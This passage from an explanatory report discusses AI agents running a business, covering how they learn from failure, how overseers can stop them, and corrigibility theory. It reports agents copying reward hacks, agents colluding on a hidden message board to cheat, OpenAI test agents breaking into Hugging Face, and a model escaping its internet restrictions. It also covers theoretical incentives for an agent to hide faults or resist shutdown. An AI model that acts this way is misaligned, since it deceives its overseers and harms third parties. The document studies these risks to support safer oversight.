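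For the booking service, a company without members would be a mistake even if it were legal. The founder is supposed to keep the power to stop the work, and a founder who has left the company no longer has any authority over it. An ordinary company would work better. The founder registers it, proves their identity to the bank, authorises the agent to act within the budget, and remains the owner. The paperwork might take a few days at the start and very little time afterwards. If the agent sends invoices to 50 strangers, those invoices come from the founder's company, and the founder will have to deal with the complaints.

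## Experiments on learning from failure

If a founder's first agent-run business loses money, whether the next one does better depends on what the agent can learn from the failure. People use the word "learning" for three different processes.

| Process | In the booking service | How long it lasts | Can deployed agents do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an error within a run | The payment company refuses the application because the website is unfinished, so the agent finishes it and reapplies | Until the run ends or the episode drops out of the context window | Yes, with mixed success |
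| Carrying a written lesson into a later run | The agent writes "finish the website before applying" and reads the note on its next project | As long as the harness keeps the note | Yes, if the harness has memory files |
| Changing the model through training | Later versions of the model finish the website first without a note | Permanently, in every copy | Not by themselves; developers do it between releases |

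An agent that has run a hundred failed shops therefore has the same model as on its first day, plus its notes.

Agents correct about half of their errors within a run. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) marked 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs by agents using websites and office programs. The agents corrected 725 of the errors without help, including 172 where they gave no clear sign of having noticed a problem. Rahman and colleagues' figure for computer use was much lower, but they counted finished tasks. An earlier recovery seemed to help with later errors of the same type but hardly with other types.

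Training can teach more general habits. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) took chains of up to five linked changes from public software projects and had the model GLM-4.6 work through each chain, building on its own earlier code. It kept only the attempts that closely matched what human programmers had done. Training GLM-4.6 on 239 of these attempts raised its score on Toolathlon, a test of long tasks with tools, by 47% in relative terms. But people chose the projects, set the standard and ran the training, and a founder's agent can't retrain itself this way halfway through a launch.

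### Errors that breed more errors

The compounding formula assumes that an agent is as likely to make a mistake on step 100 as on step 1. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests this assumption with a simple task. The model gets a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers. On each turn it is given one word, and it has to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Since the model is given both the knowledge and the plan, any mistakes it makes are in execution.

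Nearly all the models handled the first turn almost perfectly, but even the best in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

Either the growing length of the record or the mistakes in it could explain this. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. With a fully correct record, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Models did worse the more errors the record contained, and larger models were no less affected. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suspect that it comes from training models to predict likely text, because a likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

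Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, did not show the effect. Qwen3's reasoning versions stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or the harness may have helped by removing their earlier reasoning from the record. Telling models to check their previous answers did not reliably fix the problem. Showing them only the last few turns helped, but that suits keeping a running total much better than managing a business, where a promise from three weeks ago may still matter.

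Newer work suggests that reasoning only partly prevents a failed attempt from harming the next one. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem together with a failed attempt at it, and told them to check the attempt before solving the problem themselves. On hard questions from a 2025 mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 81.7% for GPT-5 and from 52% to 19% for GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model. Across the tasks, accuracy typically dropped by 10 to 20 points, and the drops remained substantial when the prompt stated that the attempt was wrong. In a number puzzle, the models' new solutions resembled the failed ones in structure.

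The two findings probably differ because the models were shown different kinds of mistakes. A reasoning model can imitate the whole line of thought in a full failed solution, but a wrong total gives it little to imitate. Agents' records contain many full failed solutions. The strongest models in the test performed only slightly worse, though, and current models are stronger.

Rewriting an agent's record to remove an error can make later work worse. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents just after they had saved a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The new model got 66% of the remaining items right when given a truthful note with the error and the correct value, compared with 51% when given an uninformative note of the same length. When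 the researchers instead rewrote the record as if the agent had saved the correct value all along, the share fell from 50% to 44%. Both the truthful note and the rewritten record contained the correct value, but the rewritten record gave the model no reason to repair the plan.

A harness could do the same damage if it summarised three days' work on the booking service as "payment page done" when the page still charges customers twice.

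### Where long runs break down

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks by controlled amounts to find out where agents fail. They either inserted extra steps into a task or joined several tasks. They did this in four settings: websites, an operating system, databases and a simulated robot. They collected more than 3,100 runs, mainly with GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet.

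As tasks were extended, success usually fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came very early on websites and later with databases and operating systems, while the robot tasks went badly after even small extensions. A constant error rate per step would produce the steepest losses at the start, so a late drop suggests that something else goes wrong in long tasks. This evidence is inconclusive because each extension could add a different number of steps.

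A language model then sorted the failures into seven types, and its labels agreed well with a person's on a sample of 40. Poor planning and forgetting mattered more as tasks grew longer. Agents sometimes forgot instructions that were still in their context window. For example, a user told one agent never to touch the payment tables in a database, and it later proposed deleting an index on them. Mona's repeated orders at the café, by contrast, apparently happened because a record had dropped out of context.

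The researchers conclude that better models alone are unlikely to solve these problems. Results from two old models are weak evidence for this, and agents can now finish far longer tasks. The researchers' examples are more persuasive, because a larger context window wouldn't help an agent that ignores an instruction already in its context.

### Keeping a record of the project

Better notes could address some of these failures. *StateHarness*, a system that Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added to Anthropic's Claude Code, has an agent keep four records outside the conversation:

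- the current problem and the agent's best guess about its cause
- a log of findings, changes, test results and decisions
- connections between parts of the project that a change might affect
- methods that have repeatedly failed

The harness turns these into a short brief that the agent sees as it works. The harness also searches for other code that a change might break. If the agent seems stuck, for example by rereading one file repeatedly, a fresh session searches the full log for overlooked evidence.

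With Claude Sonnet 5 as the model throughout, the results were:

| Measure | Claude Code | With StateHarness |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of code reorganisation completed | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| Related files correctly updated | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| Average score on five long terminal tasks | 0.427 | 0.576 |
| Bugs fixed in ChainSWE | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| Working features broken in ChainSWE | 16 | 23 |

The gains are modest. The improvement in the first row appears to be a single chain, six out of 17 instead of five, so the clearest improvement is in updating related files, which is what the records are for. The agent also broke more previously working features, and it took 28% longer on ChainSWE. More elaborate supervision is not necessarily better. A rival harness with separate manager, worker and auditor roles took about seven times as long as plain Claude Code and fixed fewer bugs.

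An agent can also remember a problem without solving it. In one task, the agent noted that its program had missed the required compression figures and that more adjustment might help, but then stopped. In another, it recorded that its tests covered 85.9% of the code when the task required 90%, then wrote more tests and reached 98.6%.

### Trying again with memory

StateHarness helps an agent within one project. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents improve over repeated attempts, using 20 invented text games with rules that no model could already know. In one game, players get promoted for stealing a colleague's lunch but not for working hard. Agents played each game five or ten times, with a score after every attempt.

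The table shows how many points two models gained between their first few attempts and their last few. On the same scale, the best human player's top scores averaged 84.

| What the agent kept from earlier attempts | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.3 | −5.1 |
| Complete records | +16.9 | +11.4 |
| Short lessons written after each attempt | +14.8 | +11.6 |
| Procedures taken from successful attempts only | +4.8 | +0.7 |
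| Files that the agent could consult when it chose (OpenCode, a coding harness) | +17.1 | +21.3 |

Performance did not improve without memory, so the gains came from experience and not from luck or practice within a single game. The method that ignored failed attempts gained very little. It also differs from the other methods in other ways, but its result fits the idea that failures are informative.

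Written lessons can also preserve a misunderstanding. In a game about making gems, one failed combination led an agent to write a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. A complete record lets the agent reconsider. *More Memory, Worse Agents* points out that deleting a bad lesson doesn't remove later lessons that the agent derived from it.

The best human player achieved a higher top score than any agent, and people tried more varied strategies than the agents did. But Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 61 over all its attempts, compared with 53.5 for that player.

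*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that IBM has already put into its watsonx Orchestrate product. The system extracts up to three written lessons from each run and merges them into guidelines. In a test built on simulated everyday apps, DeepSeek-V3.2's task completion rate was 9.5 percentage points higher with all 191 guidelines. The number of guidelines that worked best depended on the model.

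### How cheating spreads

Agents can also learn from one another, and sometimes they learn to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

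In most experiments, agents could read a file of their teammates' work, with a label showing whether the system had accepted each program. These results are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line stating that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
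| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Rejecting cheats reduced copying but did not stop it. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and agents that saw the rejected ones still cheated about five times as often as agents working alone.

Agents seem to take acceptance as permission to cheat. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, even with no example to copy. But a teammate's cheat also shows agents how to pass a test that honest code can't pass, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats.

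The cheating carried over to new problems, but mostly within the same conversation. There, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting each task with a fresh agent, as Cursor does, may therefore prevent much of the carry-over, but it would not prevent copying from a shared file. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

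The timing of a warning also matters. When the cheat had no label, a warning from an honest teammate reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. After the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used problems that honest work could not solve. Both conditions encourage cheating more than usual, but both can arise in practice. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes DeepMind's account of 100 agents working on 71 open mathematics problems. One agent found a flaw in the scoring by itself, and the trick spread through a shared library, although some agents objected. A founder can also unknowingly set an impossible target, such as fifty paying salons by June.

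### Learning from a business that failed

The games gave a clear score after each attempt, and the same action always had the same effect. The cause of failure is harder to identify in a business. If no salon signs up in the first month, the price may be too high, the advertisements may reach the wrong people, owners may not want to switch, or the agent may have been unlucky.

Agents can draw false lessons from bad luck. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, gave 11 models a choice between two tools and a log of at least 180 runs of each. One tool worked 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. After the better tool failed once by chance, a model wrote a lesson, and a new session of the same model read it along with the log. The new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note. Recent Claude and GPT-6 models showed little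 or no effect. The overall rate fell to 3.1% when the model writing the lesson got the same instruction after successes and failures and could conclude that nothing needed to change.

A new business has no such log, and building one costs money. Suppose that clicks on an advertisement cost 2.60 dollars, roughly what Claude Fable 5.2 may have paid in Andon Labs' trial. If the agent spends about 195 dollars to attract 75 visitors and none of them buys anything, it can be fairly sure that its website sells to fewer than 4% of visitors. Finding out why costs much more. The agent would need about 1,300 clicks at each price to test reliably whether a lower price would double sales from 1.7% to 3.4% of visitors. That would cost about 7,000 dollars, a third of the booking service's budget. Asking ten salon owners why they didn't sign up would be far cheaper, though they might be too polite to give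 their real reasons.

To show that it has learned from a failure, an agent should do more than record a plausible explanation in a memory file. It should list several possible causes, work out what each would imply, and pay for the cheapest evidence that could distinguish them. If the evidence points to bad luck, it should leave a sound plan alone. Its notes should also help the same model get better results in a different business than it would without them. Andon Labs could test whether notes help in this way by giving those from its 15 failed businesses to half of the agents in its next trial.

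## The human with the stop switch

Once the person ordering the booking service has set the goal and the budget, their only remaining protection is the power to stop the work. That power is useful only if the agent doesn't interfere with the stop switch, the person notices trouble in time, and the damage done by then is bearable. Theorists have mostly studied whether the agent will interfere, but in the incidents of 2026, more of the trouble came from people noticing problems too late.

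### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when a machine would let a person turn it off. A robot has a plan and three choices. It can carry out the plan without consulting the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means telling the person about the plan and waiting for them to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure how good the plan is.

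Suppose the booking service's agent wants to move every salon to a cheaper payment company. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the move is worth +10 to the founder, and a 20% chance that it is worth −15 because salons lose payments and leave. Its choices are then worth:

- Acting at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to a founder who always judges correctly: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

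Deferring is better by 3 because the founder blocks the move in exactly the cases where it would do harm. The founder's decision gives the agent information it lacks, so nobody has to program the agent to value obedience.

Real founders sometimes decide wrongly. If the founder errs at the same rate e on good and bad moves, deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 15 × e = 8 − 11e. When e is above 3/11, or about 27%, this falls below 5, the value of acting without asking, so an agent whose only goal is to help the founder does best by ignoring the founder. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

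Their own model of human error is milder because it assumes that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. The person allows a plan worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means worse judgment. If β is 5, the founder would block the good move 12% of the time and allow the bad one 5% of the time. Deferring would then be worth about 6.9, still well above 5.

How much human error the agent should tolerate depends heavily on how sure it is of its plan. The table uses the same payoffs and a fixed error rate.

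| Agent's confidence that the plan is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 8 | 27% |
| 90% | 7.5 | 9 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.75 | 9.9 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An agent certain of its goal and its plan gains nothing by deferring to a person, and it loses whenever the person might be wrong. This is a serious objection to relying on the result, because current agents are often confident and mistaken. In many of the runs Rahman and colleagues studied, the agent never noticed its first error.

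Developers could try to make agents less sure of themselves, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an agent with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies produces less value for the person, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Their model also assumes that waiting does no harm. If the delay while the founder thinks lowers the payoff by 1, the error rate at which deferring stops being worthwhile falls from 27% to 18%. An agent that runs a business faces many such delays.

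The model's designers point out another limit, which is that the person's decision is the agent's only source of information about what the person wants. An agent with other sources might do better to disable the switch, find that out for itself and then decide.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the argument depends on the programmers describing the agent's uncertainty correctly. An agent has a reason to obey a shutdown command only if the command gives it information about which actions are valuable. Suppose the programmers assume that founders care about the number of salons, and leave the agent unsure only about which salons they prefer. If a founder presses the switch because the agent is harassing salon owners, the agent's model doesn't include that objection. The agent may then treat the press as uninformative and have no reason to obey it. Carey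 shows in a set of small examples that errors of this general kind can remove the incentive to shut down.

### Corrigibility

The broader property at stake is corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. At a minimum, it must:

- tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help with them
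- refrain from manipulating or deceiving its programmers
- repair safety measures that break, or at least report the breakage
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new agents it creates

They expect most agents that maximise a score to lack this property by default. If an agent's score depends on signing up salons, it has a reason to stay on, because it will sign up fewer if someone turns it off. This reason doesn't depend on a fear of death, and it would remain even if the agent knew that its programmers had meant to give it a different goal.

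Soares and colleagues study a simplified version of the problem. They look for a scoring rule that makes an agent do its normal work until someone presses a button, and then shut down. The rule must not reward the agent for preventing or causing a press, and it must lead the agent to build only sub-agents that also obey the button.

The obvious rule gives the agent its usual score if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. The reward is hard to choose. Suppose the agent expects a score of 10 from its normal work, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the button. It could give up 1 point of that score to hide a fault from its overseers, which would cut the chance to 10%, or to alarm them on purpose, which would raise it to 90%.

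| Reward for shutting down | Expected score if it does neither | If it hides the fault | If it causes alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent hides the fault if the reward for being shut down is lower than the value of carrying on, and behaves badly to get itself shut down if the reward is higher. It leaves the button alone only when the two are equal, because it is then indifferent to being shut down.

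Indifference is a fragile solution because an agent that doesn't care whether the button works has no reason to repair it or to maintain the founder's connection to it. According to Soares and colleagues, adding penalties for deception doesn't work well either, because an agent that still benefits from misleading its programmers will look for a way to do so that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. None of the rules they examined met all of their requirements.

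*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down. People would keep the off-button out of its reach and let it earn a shutdown by doing useful work. If the AI escaped their control, it would press the button itself, which would also reveal that it had become dangerously capable. The main problem, listed in the table's last row, is that such an AI might manipulate or threaten people into shutting it down, but the paper argues that this is less serious than it looks.

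Language models do not maximise a fixed score in the way these proofs assume, so the results apply to them only loosely. But developers do train agents to finish tasks, and an agent can't finish a task while it is turned off. Some models have resisted shutdown in controlled tests. A founder who relies on a stop switch should therefore put it out of the agent's reach, for example with the bank and the model's supplier, and not count on the agent to obey a message telling it to stop.

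### How people supervise agents

Even a perfectly obedient agent needs somebody to tell it to stop. The best data on how people do this come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, many of them with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code users have to approve each action by default, but can choose to approve everything automatically.

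| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which everything is approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | about 9% |

A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping. The two rows are consistent if people change their method as they gain experience. Beginners who approve every step can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that good oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters but doesn't require approving every action.

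That is a reasonable interpretation, but the study counts only the times when users stepped in, so it can't show how often they should have but didn't. The reasons for interrupting were also mostly mundane. In 32% of cases users supplied missing technical details or corrections, in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% users already had all the help they needed. These users were mostly programmers at their desks, and half of all turns ended within about 45 seconds. Even the longest one in a thousand lasted only about 45 minutes. Supervising an agent that spends a month building a company is a very different job.

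The agents also stopped on their own, and on complex tasks they asked for clarification more often than people interrupted them. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice of approaches. Another 12% of stops were for a missing password or other access, and 11% were to get approval before acting. These agents did far better than those in Wan and colleagues' test, which almost never asked for help. But that test counted a question as a failure, whereas Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. So whether an agent asks seems to depend a good deal on what its developers reward.

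Approving every step can turn into a formality. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission. That figure alone doesn't show how carefully users reviewed the requests. Most requests may have deserved approval, or users may have been clicking without reading.

Psychologists had good reason to expect such clicking long before language models existed. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like pointer for an occasional double jump, and within about half an hour they began to miss more of the jumps. Lisanne Bainbridge drew on this work in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about pilots and factory operators. Designers automate the routine work and leave a person to watch for rare failures, a job people do badly. The operator also loses the practice needed to take over.

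In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how the reliability of automation affects people's attention. Volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. They caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. People may therefore watch a steadily reliable agent less closely than an erratic one, and as agents improve, their remaining errors could become harder to catch.

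Inattention also exposes a gap in the off-switch game. Suppose the founder approves everything without reading it. Deferring is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5, the same as acting at once. The agent has no reason to disable the switch, because nobody uses it. In the model, this agent would count as perfectly willing to defer, but its deference would not protect the founder.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

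In July 2026, without being told to, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

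The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists access to some internal datasets and service credentials, and reports no sign of tampering with the models the public uses.

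The agents apparently wanted to pass the test. According to their reasoning, which the investigators could read, the most common purpose of the attack was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer. Many already had the required answers through cheating but thought the scorer would reject answers obtained that way. In fact, OpenAI was using a version of the scorer that didn't check for this. The agents attacked another company for several days without improving their scores.

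Impossible tasks made this worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and those that did the most reasoning took the greatest risks. Some did recognise a limit. One paused, reasoning that it should do no unauthorised harm to real systems, but another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

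A stop switch existed throughout. The dates show why nobody used it sooner:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a first message for other agents |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
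| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the affected system, which erases the board; agents create a new one |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that AI agents have attacked it, without knowing whose they are |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it begins stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and tells the public |

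The alert on 19 July came 68 days after the first message and 11 days after the second board. OpenAI staff had seen parts of the problem before then. One team noticed the message board in May, but the leaders who ran the response in July were not on that team and did not know why the board mattered. They treated the outage as an ordinary security fault, fixed it and restarted the tests.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, through an AI system that sorts security alerts. Its staff then used agents to examine more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours work they would have expected to take days. The safeguards on leading commercial models blocked attempts to analyse the attack because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open model on its own machines. The intruders had spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company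 has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a person within minutes on any day.

OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some of its largest training runs, isolated its test computers more strictly and put more computing power into monitoring what agents write as they reason. It called the incident a "warning shot". On 20 July it also shut down the service that its training runs used, and reinforcement learning on its newest models for release stopped for two weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

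A booking service's agent is unlikely to do anything so dramatic, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards on these agents and asked them to find security flaws. But a founder can easily recreate the other conditions, an unreachable target and no acceptable way to give up. Bottleneck Labs told its agents to make as much money as possible, and under similar conditions they began billing strangers.

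The independent inquiry also did not assess how well the safeguards had worked, which is much of what a person with a stop switch would want to know. Greenblatt notes that METR and Redwood Research took no payment and that OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration but excluded the safeguards' performance, so outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's own account of it.

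### Halting an agent in 35 seconds

Two months later, on 20 September, an internal OpenAI model got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

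In its safety case, the written argument that the run was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI acknowledged a gap in its network controls, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The monitoring worked, but the alert was of limited use because the stop switch was broken. OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models while it repaired and tested the controls.

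In November OpenAI described replacement safeguards for the research stage, for use by staff and for release to customers, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Training now takes place without an internet connection. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically. A separate system can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

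With such a system, the September run could have ended about 19 minutes after the breach instead of nearly three hours. But the 35 seconds begin only when the order to stop is given. In July, the agents worked for 11 days after creating their second message board before an alert led OpenAI to stop them, so a faster switch alone would have made almost no difference.

It is getting harder for a person to notice that a run has gone wrong, because a long run can consist of steps that each look harmless. OpenAI describes a model that spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions so that it could publish its work on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Less persistent models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI writes that checks on single actions are no longer enough to reveal what a model is trying to do over a run that lasts for days, so a monitor has to examine the whole sequence.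 The monitor is usually another model, since no person could read it all. A model can read faster and more attentively than a person, but it can have the same blind spots as the agent it monitors.

A halt also has to reach everything the agent started. The fourth requirement for corrigibility, that new agents must obey the same shutdown command, matters in practice to anyone whose main agent has 30 sub-agents. Outside services are easier to overlook. If the founder shuts down the agents, Google will keep showing their advertisements and charging for them until somebody pauses the campaign. The server company will still renew its contract, and scheduled emails will still go out.

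Stopping one activity can also free resources for others. In August OpenAI moved its Astra models into more secure systems because of early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2%, but The Next Web reports that increases for other models offset about 85% of the decline. OpenAI's restriction allowed these increases because it covered only that class. But someone who orders an agent to stop a project should also say what happens to the project's money and computers.

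### Codes and laws

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must let a task fail if the only way to complete it is to get around the rules. The second requirement directly addresses how the agents behaved in July. Microsoft had not yet used the draft to train any model, so nobody knows how well a model trained on it would follow it.

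Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October that a company should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it in the middle of a task. Companies already have methods for managing such insiders. A new finance manager gets limited access, needs a second signature for large payments and leaves a record that others can check, however honest they seem. The same methods work on an agent whether or not it is corrigible, as long as it can't change its own permissions.

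U.S. lawmakers were stepping up efforts in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article on Rep. Lieu's website.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The law therefore does not rely on a stop button alone, although keeping people aware of a bias may do little to reduce it.

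Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The Act classes software for selecting job applicants as high-risk, but not software for booking haircuts. An agent like Mona, which interviewed and hired baristas in Stockholm, could therefore come under Article 14 because of its hiring work alone.

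### What a halt cannot undo

A stop switch prevents an agent's next action but doesn't undo earlier ones. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool uses, 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, if an agent takes a thousand steps to build a booking service, about eight of them would be irreversible. The share is probably higher for running a business than for programming, which accounted for almost half of the sample.

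The best time to limit such actions is before they happen:

| Action | After a halt | A limit set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| A bank transfer to a new supplier | The money is gone unless the supplier returns it | A daily cap, and a day's delay before the first payment to anyone new |
| A two-year software contract | The founder's company still owes the payments | The founder signs anything that lasts longer than a month |
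| An email with the wrong price to 300 salons | Recipients keep the message | The agent writes to ten salons first and waits for replies |
| A leak of customers' details | The details stay public | No real customer data until an outsider has tested the security |
| A half-finished move of the bookings to a new database | Some appointments may be missing or doubled | A backup, and a rehearsal on a copy |

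The last row shows that a halt can do damage. Article 14 calls for a halt "in a safe state", and Soares and colleagues admit that defining safe shutdown behaviour is a hard problem. For the booking service, a useful switch would probably have two settings. One would block new payments and messages but let the agent finish or reverse its database changes. The other would cut everything off immediately, for cases where the agent itself seems to be the danger.

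Budget caps are the simplest protection because they work while the founder sleeps. A founder who gives the agent the whole 20,000 dollars on the first day could lose all of it overnight. If the founder instead caps spending at 300 dollars a day and checks the accounts every evening, a bad day costs at most 300 dollars in cash. The bank or card company should enforce the cap, since an agent that controls its own spending limit can raise it.

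However, a cap on payments doesn't limit what the company commits to pay later. A ten-year contract at 250 dollars a month would stay under a daily cap of 300 dollars but commit the company to 30,000 dollars, one and a half times the entire budget. Refunds, fines and compensation can also exceed the budget. The founder can limit some of these liabilities by running the service through a company with limited liability and by requiring approval for a contract's total value instead of its first payment.

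Releasing the money in stages lets the founder decide whether to continue at the points where they are likely to learn something. The agent might get 2,000 dollars to build a trial version, another 5,000 once ten salons have used it for two weeks, and the rest when some of them have paid. The founder then has to judge only whether real salons use the service, which takes no knowledge of programming. Staged funding also gives the agent an acceptable way to fail, because it can report that only four salons signed up and ask what to do. But since the next payment depends on reaching ten, the agent might invent the other six, so the founder should telephone a few of the salons.

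Approvals work best when they are rare. If the founder has to approve only the irreversible actions, a thousand steps produce about eight requests, which a person can read properly. But somebody has to identify those actions correctly. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the agent that deleted the only copy of an experiment would not have asked for approval. It is safer for the harness to require approval for whole categories of action, such as deleting files or writing to more than 20 people, even if some requests turn out to be unnecessary.

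Someone must also be available to approve the agent's requests. An agent that waits three days for an answer about a payment may lose the supplier, and founders who find the requests annoying will be tempted to turn them off.

### Whether a stop switch is enough

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues, all then at Hugging Face, argue that the more control people give up, the greater the risks to people. By fully autonomous agents, they mean systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits that people set in advance. They see many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit in full autonomy, and prefer agents that leave people some of the control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack and people prevented a disaster by checking the warning against other systems.

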